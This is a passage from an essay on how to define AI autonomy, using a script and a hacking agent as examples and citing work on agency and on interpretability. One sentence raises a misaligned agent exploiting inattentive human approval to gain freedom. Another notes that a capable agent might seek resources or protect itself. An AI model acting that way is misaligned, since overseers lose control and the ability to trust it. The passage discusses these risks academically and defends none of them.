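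A single threshold for autonomy probably won't serve every purpose well. Mayoral-Vilches wants a high bar to protect people by limiting how many vendors can claim autonomy and tempt buyers to stop supervising. For weapons, however, a high bar leaves people less protected, because it helps governments that want to avoid restrictions keep their weapons below the threshold.

### What the choice misses

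Knowing that a system is independent doesn't help much in predicting how it will behave once people leave it alone. Curfew and a language-model agent may both run all night without help, but only Curfew's behaviour can be predicted by reading its code. The AI Act partly makes up for this by separately requiring inference, and NATO does so by contrasting predictable automated systems with autonomous ones whose course of action may be unpredictable. Directive 3000.09's definition makes no such distinction, so it gives the same label to the gun turret and a weapon that devises its own plan of attack.

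A definition based on human intervention can also give too much credit to a human who does very little. Feng and colleagues worry that users of a Level 4 agent will lose interest and approve whatever it asks, and that a misaligned agent, one with aims contrary to its user's, might exploit this to gain more freedom. Such an agent would still be rated less autonomous than one at Level 5. A click shows that a person intervened, but not that they had the time and information to refuse. Whether they did concerns the quality of supervision more than the nature of the agent.

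Adding adaptiveness as a separate factor helps, but the versions in the AI Act and in Taddeo and Blanchard's proposal are mainly about learning during use, which many of the agents that cause concern in cybersecurity don't need to do. A model with fixed weights can meet a network its developers never saw, try something, read the result and try something else. Reviewers could test exactly the model that an organisation will deploy and still fail to anticipate what it does, because the situation is new even though the model hasn't changed. The adaptation criterion was meant to pick out this ability to adjust to an unfamiliar situation, but the AI Act, Directive 3000.09 and paragraph 25 have no term for it.

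## Is adaptation enough, or must a system also choose its own goals?

A language-model agent seems to adapt to the network it encounters in a way that a vulnerability scanner does not, but the difference is hard to define. The scanner also behaves differently on different websites, and the agent's weights stay as fixed during the job as the scanner's code. Without a more exact definition of "adapts", a vendor could claim that almost any product meets the adaptation criterion. Even an exact definition wouldn't satisfy everyone, because many philosophers think that a system that adapts only to reach somebody else's goal is not autonomous at all.

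### Earlier accounts of adapting

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the best-known textbook in the field, calls an agent autonomous to the extent that it relies on what it observes more than on what its designer knew beforehand. Curfew has very little autonomy by this measure, since its author supplied both the passwords and the addresses. A script that searched the warehouse each night for new devices would have slightly more.

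Mole is harder to classify because the definition doesn't settle whether knowledge from training data counts as the designer's knowledge or the model's own past experience. When Mole tries a printer because printers often keep old passwords, the idea probably came from text in the model's training data, and perhaps no engineer who worked on Mole had ever thought of it. It could still count as the designer's knowledge, because the developer put it into the product, and then Mole relies heavily on prior knowledge. If it counts as the model's own experience, Mole relies on prior knowledge much less.

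Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, distinguish autonomy from adaptability. They call a system interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state, autonomous if it can change its state without a stimulus, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which it changes state. They expect an agent to have all three properties. Under these definitions, autonomy is easy to achieve, since anything with an internal timer has it, and "intelligent adaptation" would be a sign of adaptability.

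They also make each property relative to a level of abstraction, the set of features an observer chooses to track. Someone who counts the clock as part of Curfew will say that Curfew starts by itself every night and is therefore autonomous. Someone who counts only the forty lines of script will treat the clock as an outside stimulus and call Curfew merely interactive.

Boden (1993), in *Autonomy and Artificiality*, noticed that AI researchers had two conflicting intuitions about autonomy. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon had described an ant whose complicated path came from simple reactions to each obstacle on the ground, and it is natural to think that such a creature is under the control of its surroundings. But the people who built insect-like robots in the early 1990s thought the real puppet was a robot that followed a plan someone had written for it. Boden reconciled the two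 by treating autonomy as a matter of degree with three aspects:

- how far the system's past experience, and not just its present surroundings, shapes its response
- how far the system generated its own controlling mechanisms, instead of having them imposed from outside
- how far it can reflect on those mechanisms and selectively change them

The first aspect makes explicit a condition that the textbook definition needs, which is that percepts must change how the system responds later. A thermostat relies entirely on its current percept, and nobody thinks this makes it more autonomous. To illustrate the second, Boden describes simulated robots whose neural networks developed through artificial evolution. If a task didn't require whiskers, the network could lose its links to them and use the spare units for the eyes, although no engineer had planned this. A language model's weights also come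 from training rather than direct design, though developers choose what the training rewards. As for the third, an agent can usually reread and rewrite its plan but not its weights.

So Mole would do fairly well on the first aspect, arguably well on the second and moderately on the third. Boden's account is a good guide to what people care about when they talk about autonomy, but it doesn't include a procedure for deciding whether a particular system has adapted.

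### The mouse and the cheese

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, supply such a procedure. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would probably choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, however well it blocks the pipe, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues object that an earlier definition, by Orseau and colleagues, could wrongly classify the rock as an agent, because it depends on whether an objective gives a compressed description of what a system actually does.

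Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can try to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so the mouse moves as intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left.

A mouse that tries to go right can find the cheese in two ways. It may move right as intended when the cheese is there (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675), or it may slip left when the cheese is on the left (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025). Its total chance is 0.70. If it tries to go left, its chance is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30.

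Now suppose an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1. Going right now succeeds 30% of the time and going left 70%. A mouse that knows about the change switches to the left, while a clockwork mouse keeps turning right, as it always does. Until the cheese moved, both mice went right and succeeded 70% of the time, so nobody could have told them apart by watching.

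The same arithmetic shows which changes make a useful test.

| Chance of moving as intended | Chance that cheese is on the right | Success going right | Success going left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 55% | 45% | Right |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 50% | 50% | Either |

In the third row the ice is so bad that the mouse usually slips, and it does best by aiming away from the cheese. In the fourth row the cheese is less predictable, but going right is still better, so an agent and a clockwork mouse would behave identically. An experimenter can tell them apart only by making a change that alters the best choice.

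The mouse must also be able to find out that the cheese has moved. If the experimenter moves it for a single trial and leaves no sign, even an ideal agent will go right. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish changes that come before an agent settles on its policy from changes that come afterwards, when it can no longer respond. One way to apply the test is to keep the change in place for many trials so the mouse can learn, and record what it does once its behaviour has settled.

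Further experiments can identify the mouse's goal. Suppose the experimenter makes the mouse's chance of getting cheese the same wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, enough experiments of this kind will correctly identify every decision and every goal in a system. These assumptions are demanding because agents must respond optimally to every change, and the experimenter must be able to impose any deterministic relationship between the variables. Real hacking agents are often clumsy, so an agent that fails to switch may have noticed the change but not worked out how to respond.

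### Thermostats and frozen policies

The definition has some awkward results. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold. The thermostat does not adapt, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt and counts as an agent.

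Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. They count the training process as an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but generally not the resulting policy, because it is frozen once training stops. They admit that having to consider how a system was made may seem inconvenient, but they regard it as a discovery that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

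That seems right about thermostats, but it makes products harder to judge. A vulnerability scanner that fails the test by itself passes if the system includes the company that updates its signatures. If Mole's vendor rewrites Mole's instructions overnight whenever it gets stuck, the two adapt as a pair, whether or not Mole does. Buyers who want to know whether Mole itself adapts have to keep the vendor's engineers from changing it during the test.

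### Can a system adapt without changing its weights?

Like a frozen policy, a language model normally works with fixed weights, but it can still adapt during a session because its input includes everything that has happened in the session so far.

A third mouse could follow a fixed rule of going to whichever side had the cheese more often on its last five visits. Five visits after the cheese moved to the left, this mouse would go left about 99% of the time and its success rate would be back to nearly 70%, even though nobody had altered its rule.

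Whether the third mouse passes depends on whether its policy means the complete rule, including the part about the last five visits, which never changed, or its way of choosing on a given visit, which changed completely. The second reading fits better with the repeated trials that Kenton and colleagues describe, in which the mouse revises its decision rule based on earlier trials. On that reading, a language-model agent can also pass, with each attempt at an exploit treated like a visit to the cheese. The agent has adapted to how its actions affect the world if it reads the error from a website that strips out quotation marks, sends something without them, and would have sent something different had the site stripped out brackets. This extends the definition beyond the cases in *Discovering Agents*, which contains no experiment on language models.

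Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on the causal definition and reach a similar view. They require a system to generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. They rate a thermostat as having no adaptation and language models as having "contextual" adaptation, which means adjusting to the conversation without changing parameters. A robotic gripper that updates its grasp after each failure has "parametric" adaptation, and people have "reflective" adaptation because they can abandon trial and error and reason from rules. Miehling and colleagues assigned these ratings by applying their three conditions to typical examples, and did not test the systems. They also hold that a language model has only correlations between prompts and responses, while a self-driving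 car has a model of what its actions do. The claim about the language model concerns its internals and needs separate evidence.

For an AI agent, it helps to distinguish three ways of adapting by what changes and how long the change lasts.

| Way of adapting | What changes | How long it lasts | What Mole might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The model's weights | Until the next training run | Try better exploits after its developer trains it on past failures |
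| Memory | Notes that the scaffold saves for later sessions | Until someone deletes or replaces them | Check the printers first next month |
| Context | The text of the current session | Until the session ends | Rewrite an exploit after an error message |

Retraining normally involves the developer, who can test the new version before releasing it. Changes caused by memory are easier to overlook. An auditor might approve Mole's weights and scaffold in January and find it behaving differently in March, although both are unchanged, because it has accumulated two months of notes about the bank. Adaptation within the context is lost when the context ends, but it lets an agent cope with an unexpected problem overnight.

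ElSaid, Desell and Krutz, in *Is Adaptivity a Core Property of Intelligent Systems?*, count a system as adaptive if it has any kind of memory. A network with a single recurrent cell qualifies because the cell carries information from one input to the next, while a pre-trained image network with millions of weights does not qualify. A language model that carries information forward through a session would be adaptive by this standard, regardless of its size. They also point out that regulators may require an autopilot not to adapt. Such an autopilot can still fly a plane for hours without help, so a buyer may have good reason to want independence without adaptation.

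*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) defines adaptation much more strictly. A system is adaptive to the extent that it performs competitively across diverse tasks with no hyperparameters for people to tune. Hyperparameters are usually settings such as the learning rate, but Kriuk also counts the choice of a prompt template, and says that when a person makes such choices, "the human has been moved, not removed." No existing system has reached zero human-tuned hyperparameters.

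Unlike "flexibility", hyperparameters can be counted, but the count measures how much a system depends on the people who set it up, which is closer to independence than to adaptation. An agent might need fifty settings from its engineers and still deal with every obstacle on an unfamiliar network. Kriuk also complains that a large language model remains a language model even when a decision tree would suit the problem better. That is true of its weights, but an agent with a coding tool can write and run a decision tree.

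### Adaptive to what?

Suppose the cheese stays on the right but the ice gets more slippery, so that the third mouse moves as intended only a quarter of the time. It still sees the cheese on the right and heads right, but succeeds only about 30% of the time. A mouse that tracked which choice had succeeded more often, instead of where the cheese was, would learn to head left. The third mouse therefore adapts to changes in where the cheese is but not to changes in the ice, and arguing about whether it "really" adapts would be pointless.

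The engineer Lotfi Zadeh wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend this point to agency in general. They start from an account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to reach that goal. They argue that an observer has to make a choice before judging whether a system meets any of these conditions. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees fits the description "wants the room at 20 degrees", so the observer needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. A fixed policy is adaptive if any difference in output counts as adaptation, but not if the observer requires its response to the same input to change. The paper calls the full set of these choices a reference frame.

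Kenton and colleagues had already conceded part of this. Their procedure will label the mouse's position as its goal if a researcher leaves the cheese out of the model and records only the position.

Abel and colleagues seem to go too far in describing the choice of frame as arbitrary. They offer a philosophical argument and leave the formal proof to later work. Even a proof that every judgment needs a frame wouldn't make all frames equally good. A car's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but courts can still fine drivers for speeding because everyone measures speed against the road. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that one might prefer frames with more predictive or explanatory power.

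The choices are fairly easy for a security product. The boundary could include the model, the scaffold and any saved notes, but not the vendor's staff. The relevant changes could be a patched server, a renumbered network, and a filter that blocks a different character. A tester could then report that Mole copes with renumbering but not with a new login system. The adaptation criterion also requires that the designers did not program for the change, which excludes the third mouse, since its author clearly expected the cheese to move. This requirement is harder to judge for a language model, because nobody has a full list of what its training prepared it for.

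### The case for requiring its own goals

None of these mice chose to want cheese, so according to a long tradition in philosophy they lack autonomy, however well they adapt. In *Fully autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2019) contrasts engineers' use of "autonomous", which assumes a fixed purpose such as driving safely from one place to another, with Kant's idea of giving oneself the law. The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "law". A being would be autonomous in Kant's sense if it devoted itself to knowledge or justice because it had decided to, but not if it had a goal it could never change.

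Several writers on AI put the ability to choose one's own goals at the top of a scale. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this strong autonomy, and calls choosing how to reach a goal set by someone else weak autonomy. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) reserves the highest of three levels for systems that develop their own objectives, and opposes building them without responsible human oversight. Kriuk distinguishes general from adaptive intelligence by the ability to form one's own goals, and the ISO/IEC definition of an autonomous system also depends on the ability to change a goal or domain of use.

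Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, gives the best argument that an autonomous system must choose its own goals. He starts from the fear that a superintelligent machine might develop interests opposed to ours, and asks what the machine would need for that to happen. He accepts Boden's three aspects as a way to build autonomy out of mechanical parts, but finds them insufficient because a system could learn from experience, organise itself and modify its own mechanisms without having any plan for its life. He argues that a fully autonomous agent must be able to form its own life-plan and revise it in light of experience and evidence.

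Wheeler admits that it's hard to say what would make a plan the machine's own, or whether the machine would have to be conscious. He suggests an easier question: whether an AI could add new beliefs, desires and values to the set that governs its behaviour. Some neuroscientists think the brain does this by Bayesian inference, which means updating probabilities in light of evidence. AI researchers have used this method for decades. The suggestion works well for beliefs, but it is less clear what evidence would make a desire more probable, so the hardest part of the problem may remain unsolved.

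According to a well-known argument, a machine would never change its final goal. An agent that wants cheese will get less of it if it stops wanting cheese, so judged by its current goal, the change would be a mistake. Totschnig replies that this argument rests on doubtful assumptions about what goals are. He thinks an AI that came to understand the world and itself in a general way might well revise its goals, as people do, though he claims only that such an AI is possible.

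Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that full autonomy requires goal-setting, a real choice among worthwhile options and the capacity to examine one's own values. They use the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit who can drink his drop of water now or later. He has a choice but hardly directs his own life. They compare current AI systems to people whose upbringing has imposed values on them, but say that the systems, unlike those people, can't criticise the values they acquired in training.

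Formosa and colleagues go further and deny that current AI has even the basic agency of a bacterium, partly because language models do not adapt dynamically to new contexts. That is no longer true of agents that revise an attack halfway through. They also object that people specified the models' objectives, but bacteria didn't choose survival as a goal either. They could answer that a bacterium acts to keep itself alive, so its goal matters to it in a way that a payroll server doesn't matter to Mole. That difference is real, but it changes the criterion from choosing goals to having something at stake.

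In *The Autonomy Threshold*, Hood (2025) gives the most sweeping version of the requirement that a system choose its own goals. Hood holds that a system is autonomous if and only if it generates its own final standard of success and no outside party can override that standard. By this definition, no deployed system is autonomous, because each relies on loss functions, reward signals or human oversight for its standard. Hood also argues that a system either has this independence or lacks it, so "levels of autonomy" make no sense.

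Hood calls this a theorem, but it depends mostly on the definition of "autonomous", and anyone who defines the word differently can accept the argument and keep their own usage. The argument against levels also doesn't apply to one of its main targets, SAE's levels for cars, because they grade automation rather than independence of judgment. The second condition has the same odd result as Mayoral-Vilches's veto rule, which is that an AI can become autonomous without any change to its workings. This would happen if an AI had generated its own objectives and the company that owned it lost the only password for changing them.

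### Where the requirement belongs

The own-goals criterion makes sense for questions about moral standing and blame. If a machine could form and examine values, we might owe it some respect and hold it responsible for what it did. Formosa and colleagues have these questions in mind, and Wheeler says a self-driving car is not blameworthy because it has only a milder kind of autonomy.

Whether a system chooses its own goals also has some relevance to existential risk, though less than one might expect. Wheeler's guiding intuition is that the threat arises only from a fully autonomous machine. But Kenton and colleagues mention a familiar reason to doubt this: a capable agent might try to acquire resources or protect itself because doing so helps with almost any goal, including one that people gave it. Such a machine could be extremely dangerous without having chosen its ultimate goal.

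The criterion is of little use in security engineering because it puts Curfew, Mole and every other current tool in the same class. It also leaves out the harm a system can do without choosing its own goals, as Wheeler's own example shows. An Uber test car in Arizona detected a woman pushing a bicycle six seconds before it hit and killed her. The software classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. About a second before impact, it determined that emergency braking was necessary, but the engineers had not made automatic emergency braking available because they worried about false alarms. The car's lack of its own goals did not make it safer. Similarly, a bank that loses its payroll records to an AI agent suffers the same loss whether the agent or a criminal chose the target.

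Mole chose to look for a printer without being told to, but this was a subgoal of the task it had been given. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that most current work on goal formation concerns subgoals of this kind, and describes today's systems as driven mainly by prompts, preset objectives or rewards. Miehling and colleagues would call this autonomy in means, not ends. The distinction is less clear when the instructions are vague. If the bank only says "find out how bad things are", Mole has to decide what counts as bad, which goes somewhat beyond choosing the means.

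Refusing an order is not good evidence that a system has its own goals. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) describes a fully autonomous car that will not break traffic laws for its passenger. The car follows goals that its developer permanently built in. An agent that refuses to attack a hospital may also be following built-in goals.

A bank needs to know whether Mole is pursuing anything other than its assignment, and the method from the mouse example could help test this. Suppose the tester changes the network, in a way Mole can detect, so that printer passwords no longer open anything connected with the task. If Mole stops collecting the passwords, they were only a means to the task. If it continues, it has either failed to recognize the change or is pursuing something the bank didn't ask for. The bank should investigate in both cases, but it doesn't have to settle whether the goal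 is Mole's own in Kant's sense.

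## How does understanding differ from pattern matching inside a model?

A system can adapt, and could even choose its own goals, without anyone knowing how it makes its choices. When a website's filter blocks an exploit and Mole retries it without the quotation marks, the second attempt looks the same whether the model worked out what the filter does or repeated a familiar fix. Any difference lies in the computation between reading the website's error message and writing the new command. Researchers can now examine parts of that computation, but they first need to know what to look for, because "pattern matching" and "understanding" each have several meanings.

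### What the two terms cover

At least four mechanisms go by the name of pattern matching, and each could have produced Mole's second attempt.

- *Exact lookup*: the model has stored this very error message with a reply that worked, and repeats the reply.
- *Template filling*: the model has stored a standard fix with gaps in it, and inserts this site's address and the name of the form field.
- *Reliance on correlates*: the model responds to something that usually accompanies the right answer but doesn't make it right. Perhaps most old booking forms strip quotation marks, so Mole drops them whenever it meets an old booking form, whatever this one does.
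- *A collection of narrow rules*: the model has one rule for stripped quotation marks and another for stripped brackets, and nothing connects them.

In each case, the model has no representation of why the new command should work. Exact lookup is easy to dismiss because changing a single character defeats it, unless the table is as vast as the one the philosopher Ned Block imagined. A collection of narrow rules is much harder to dismiss, because a large enough collection would handle almost every filter in use and much human skill probably works the same way. For example, a tester who has met forty kinds of filter may never have asked what they have in common.

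"Understanding" is no more uniform.

- *Linked concepts*: the model has one internal representation of a quotation mark, active whether the mark appears as typed, in web encoding or as a word in a manual, and connected to its representation of a database query.
- *A tracked state of the world*: the model keeps a record of this particular site, including that the booking form has a filter and the login page has none.
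- *A general principle*: the model represents why such attacks work, which is that the site passes a visitor's text to a database that treats part of it as a command. The principle covers brackets too, and filters that nobody has written yet.
- *Conscious grasp*: the system has an experience of seeing why the fix works.

Mayoral-Vilches doesn't say which of these he requires. An experimenter can look for the first three in a model's workings. Whether anything found there could establish the fourth is a disputed question about consciousness. The best-known argument about machine understanding is often read as an argument about consciousness too.

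### Searle's room

The American philosopher John Searle published the argument in 1980, in "Minds, Brains, and Programs". Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in slips of paper with Chinese characters on them. He looks up the characters by shape, copies out the ones the rulebook gives as a reply, and passes them back. The replies convince the people outside that he is a native speaker, yet he doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer running a program does nothing he isn't doing in the room, so running a program can't be enough for understanding, however well the machine behaves.

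According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the system, and the understanding belongs to the whole, including the rulebook and the slips of paper. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But "I don't understand" is a report from the part of him that speaks English, and that part wouldn't obviously know about everything else his brain was running. The reply shows that Searle hasn't ruled out understanding in the system, though it gives no reason to think there is any.

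According to the robot reply, symbols connected only to other symbols mean nothing, but cameras and motors could connect them to the world. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the problem of how symbols get their meaning the symbol grounding problem. An AI agent has part of this connection to the world, since a real printer responds when Mole sends it a command. Searle objected that the camera's signals would reach him as more symbols to look up. A third reply involves a program that simulates every nerve cell of a Chinese speaker. Searle answered that a simulation copies the brain's formal structure but not its power to produce understanding.

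Daniel Dennett objected to the picture of a man shuffling slips of paper according to a rulebook, which he called an "intuition pump". He argued that a rulebook that could sustain any conversation would have to contain memory and an enormous amount of knowledge about the world, which people leave out when they imagine the man. This seems right, and it explains why the details of how a program works might matter more than the story suggests.

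For classifying security tools, though, the main weakness of Searle's argument is that, if it is sound, it applies to every possible program, whether the program consults a table or calculates from a general principle. An understanding criterion that relied on it would put Curfew, Mole and all their successors in the same class, just as the own-goals criterion puts all current tools in one class.

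### Floridi's agency without intelligence

Luciano Floridi also denies that language models understand anything, but he still considers them agents. *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (Floridi, 2023) argues that people have separated the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent or to understand. The models process the form of texts, not their meaning, and use statistics to achieve what people achieve through understanding. Floridi compares them to lazy students who assemble a coherent essay from a dozen references without having understood much. Unlike a sea wave, which changes a beach without learning from it, the models can learn to do better.

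On this view, Mole could be a full agent, and could adapt to one unfamiliar network after another, without any understanding. Anyone who wants to make understanding a requirement for autonomy then has to explain what the requirement is for, since success doesn't depend on it.

Floridi's evidence that the models understand nothing is weaker than his point about agency. He relies partly on their mistakes, such as ChatGPT's foolish answer in January 2023 when asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, but he noted even then that such errors soon disappear. If they do, agency without understanding becomes more remarkable, but it also becomes more plausible that the models have acquired some understanding. His other reason is that the models work on the form of texts, but this doesn't establish what they build from that form.

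*Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, written in reply, takes nearly the reverse position. It disputes that the systems lack intelligence but doubts that they are agents, and proposes reserving the word "agent" for something that things can be "up to". Floridi has kept to his view. According to a talk notice from the Moritz College of Law, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, he suggests that people stop debating whether AI "really" thinks and ask what kind of agents these systems are. That is sensible advice for a regulator, but it doesn't help a buyer who has to guess what an agent will do on a network it hasn't encountered before.

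### Beckmann and Queloz's three tiers

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, treat understanding as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. They start from a common idea in the theory of knowledge, that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect. They distinguish three varieties, each tied to something researchers can look for in a model. Conceptual understanding connects the many appearances of one thing. State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts and keeps track as the facts change. Principled understanding replaces separate facts with a compact mechanism that generates them. These varieties correspond to the first three senses above, and the account leaves conscious grasp aside.

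Their evidence for the lowest tier includes a 2024 experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. As a language model reads, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of these numbers, which researchers call features. The Anthropic researchers found a feature that became active at mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, at indirect descriptions of it, and at photographs of it. To rule out a feature for bridges in general, they checked that it reached its strongest activity only for the Golden Gate Bridge. To test whether the feature affected the model's output, they set it to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model then answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

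The third step matters most because it shows that the rest of the model uses the feature. A sceptic can say that the feature is still only a functional stand-in for a concept. Beckmann and Queloz largely accept this, since they speak of an analogue of human concepts and expect its differences from them to matter.

For the highest tier they cite "grokking", in which a small network first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. Much later in training, it suddenly starts getting new ones right, and its internal description becomes simpler at about the same time, as if it had replaced a list with a rule. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what one such network had learned. Its task was to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where sums wrap around, as 9 plus 5 makes 2 on a twelve-hour clock. The network had stopped storing answers and was adding by combining rotations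 around a circle. This mechanism has as strong a claim as any to be called a grasp of a principle, though the principle covers only addition on that clock.

### How language models add

Full-sized language models add in a much less elegant way. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) classified individual neurons by the simple rule that each appeared to follow. Some respond when the answer falls in a certain range and others when its digits fit a certain pattern, and each raises the scores of the answers that fit. One neuron, for example, raises the scores of outputs such as 5, 05 and 005. No neuron calculates the sum, but the right answer gets the highest score because it fits more of the rules than any other answer does, hence the subtitle's phrase "a bag of heuristics".

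Five months later, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They replaced part of the model with a substitute built from 30 million features that are easier to interpret, and graphed how those features influenced one another on a given prompt. They then checked the graph by suppressing or swapping features in the original model. For 36 + 59, the model runs two calculations in parallel. One estimates the sum's rough size, which is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and since one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, the sum must end in 5. If "near 92" means within five or so, 95 is the only number that fits both results.

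The last-digit step is a stored table, so it is a plain kind of pattern matching, but schoolchildren memorise the same table. The model also uses it far outside arithmetic exercises. The feature for 6 and 9 is active when the model is about to write the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, because adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. "Pattern matching" describes the parts fairly well, because each is a narrow rule, but it describes the whole rather badly, because together the parts work for sums in general, even in text without a plus sign.

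When asked how it had got 95, the model described the method taught in school, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but it hadn't used that method. It had learned to add and to explain addition from different aspects of its training, so its explanation doesn't reliably show how it adds. Similarly, if Mole reports that it dropped the quotation marks because a filter was removing them, it may be right about the website but wrong about how it chose the command.

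### Planning and intermediate steps

Some of the other traces look less like a collection of separate rules. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the couplet with a line about a starving rabbit. The model appears to have planned the rhyme in advance rather than improvising until the end of the line. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line, and they influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. To confirm this, the researchers injected a different target word into 25 poems, and in 70% of cases the model wrote a line that ended with the injected word. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, which could mean that the model doesn't always plan or that their tools didn't detect it.

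The researchers also gave the model the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model could reach Austin in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or directly, because Dallas and Austin often appeared together in its training data. The graph showed that both routes contributed to the answer on this prompt. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered Sacramento, so the intermediate step did affect the answer.

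By 2026 researchers had run the same kind of experiment on newer models and in larger numbers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, it estimates how a small change in the activations would affect the model's tendency to produce that word, now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. Applied to a single moment in the computation, it gives a short list of words that the model is disposed to produce, even if it never does.

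For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 reached the top of the list in the order the calculation requires, followed by 49.

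In another experiment relevant to linked concepts, the researchers replaced the model's representation of one country with that of another, making the same swap whether the prompt asked for the capital, the language or the continent. When they replaced France with China, all three answers changed to suit China. Several different operations therefore used the same stored representation, as they should if it is a concept. But across a wider set that included months, animals and number words, the swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked most often for countries and least often for number words.

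### The same fact used in two ways

Gurnee and colleagues also found that a model can use the same fact through different mechanisms, depending on the task. They showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage that never mentions its language, then replaced the model's internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French".

| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
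| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the country's currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts it | Yes | Yes |

The model must have information about the language in every row, or it couldn't continue in Spanish. In the last two tasks, that information reaches the output by a route the swap doesn't affect. The result held across eight passages. A similar test used eleven passages of text broken into lines. The model ended its own lines at about the right width, although no character count appeared in the lens and altering its representations of numbers made no difference. When the model was asked how many characters a line had, the count appeared in the lens, and altering it changed the answer.

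Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) distinguishes automatic processing from flexible processing. It compares the first to a brain adjusting a reader's posture unnoticed, and the second to the reader planning a trip to the shops. Automatic processing isn't the same as pattern matching, since a model can write good Spanish automatically, and doing so takes a great deal of grammar, some of which may be quite general. But flexible processing lets the system apply what it has registered to a question it wasn't prepared for, which people usually want when they ask for understanding.

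None of this shows that anything in the model is conscious. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on experience and claim only that the representations play some of the roles that conscious access plays in people. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compare the findings with their own theory of the human brain and see several close similarities. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, accepts the key claims and calls the lens useful but limited.

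The question of whether a system understands or matches patterns therefore seems badly posed, because one system may do both. Beckmann and Queloz proposed asking which mechanisms within a model carry out a given task. The Dallas example suggests asking about units smaller than a task, since two mechanisms can contribute to one word. In one night, Mole might track which machines trust the printer, choose its first target from habit, and fill in a template for the exploit.

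This is a problem for the understanding criterion as it stands. Read literally, the criterion excludes systems whose choices rest on surface regularities *alone*, so a model can meet it very easily by relying mostly on a shortcut and slightly on a real intermediate step. A stricter reading, in which no important choice may rest on a shortcut, would probably exclude human experts. A usable version would have to name the decisions that matter, such as whether a machine lies inside the agreed test area, and require understanding for those.

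### How much the tools can see

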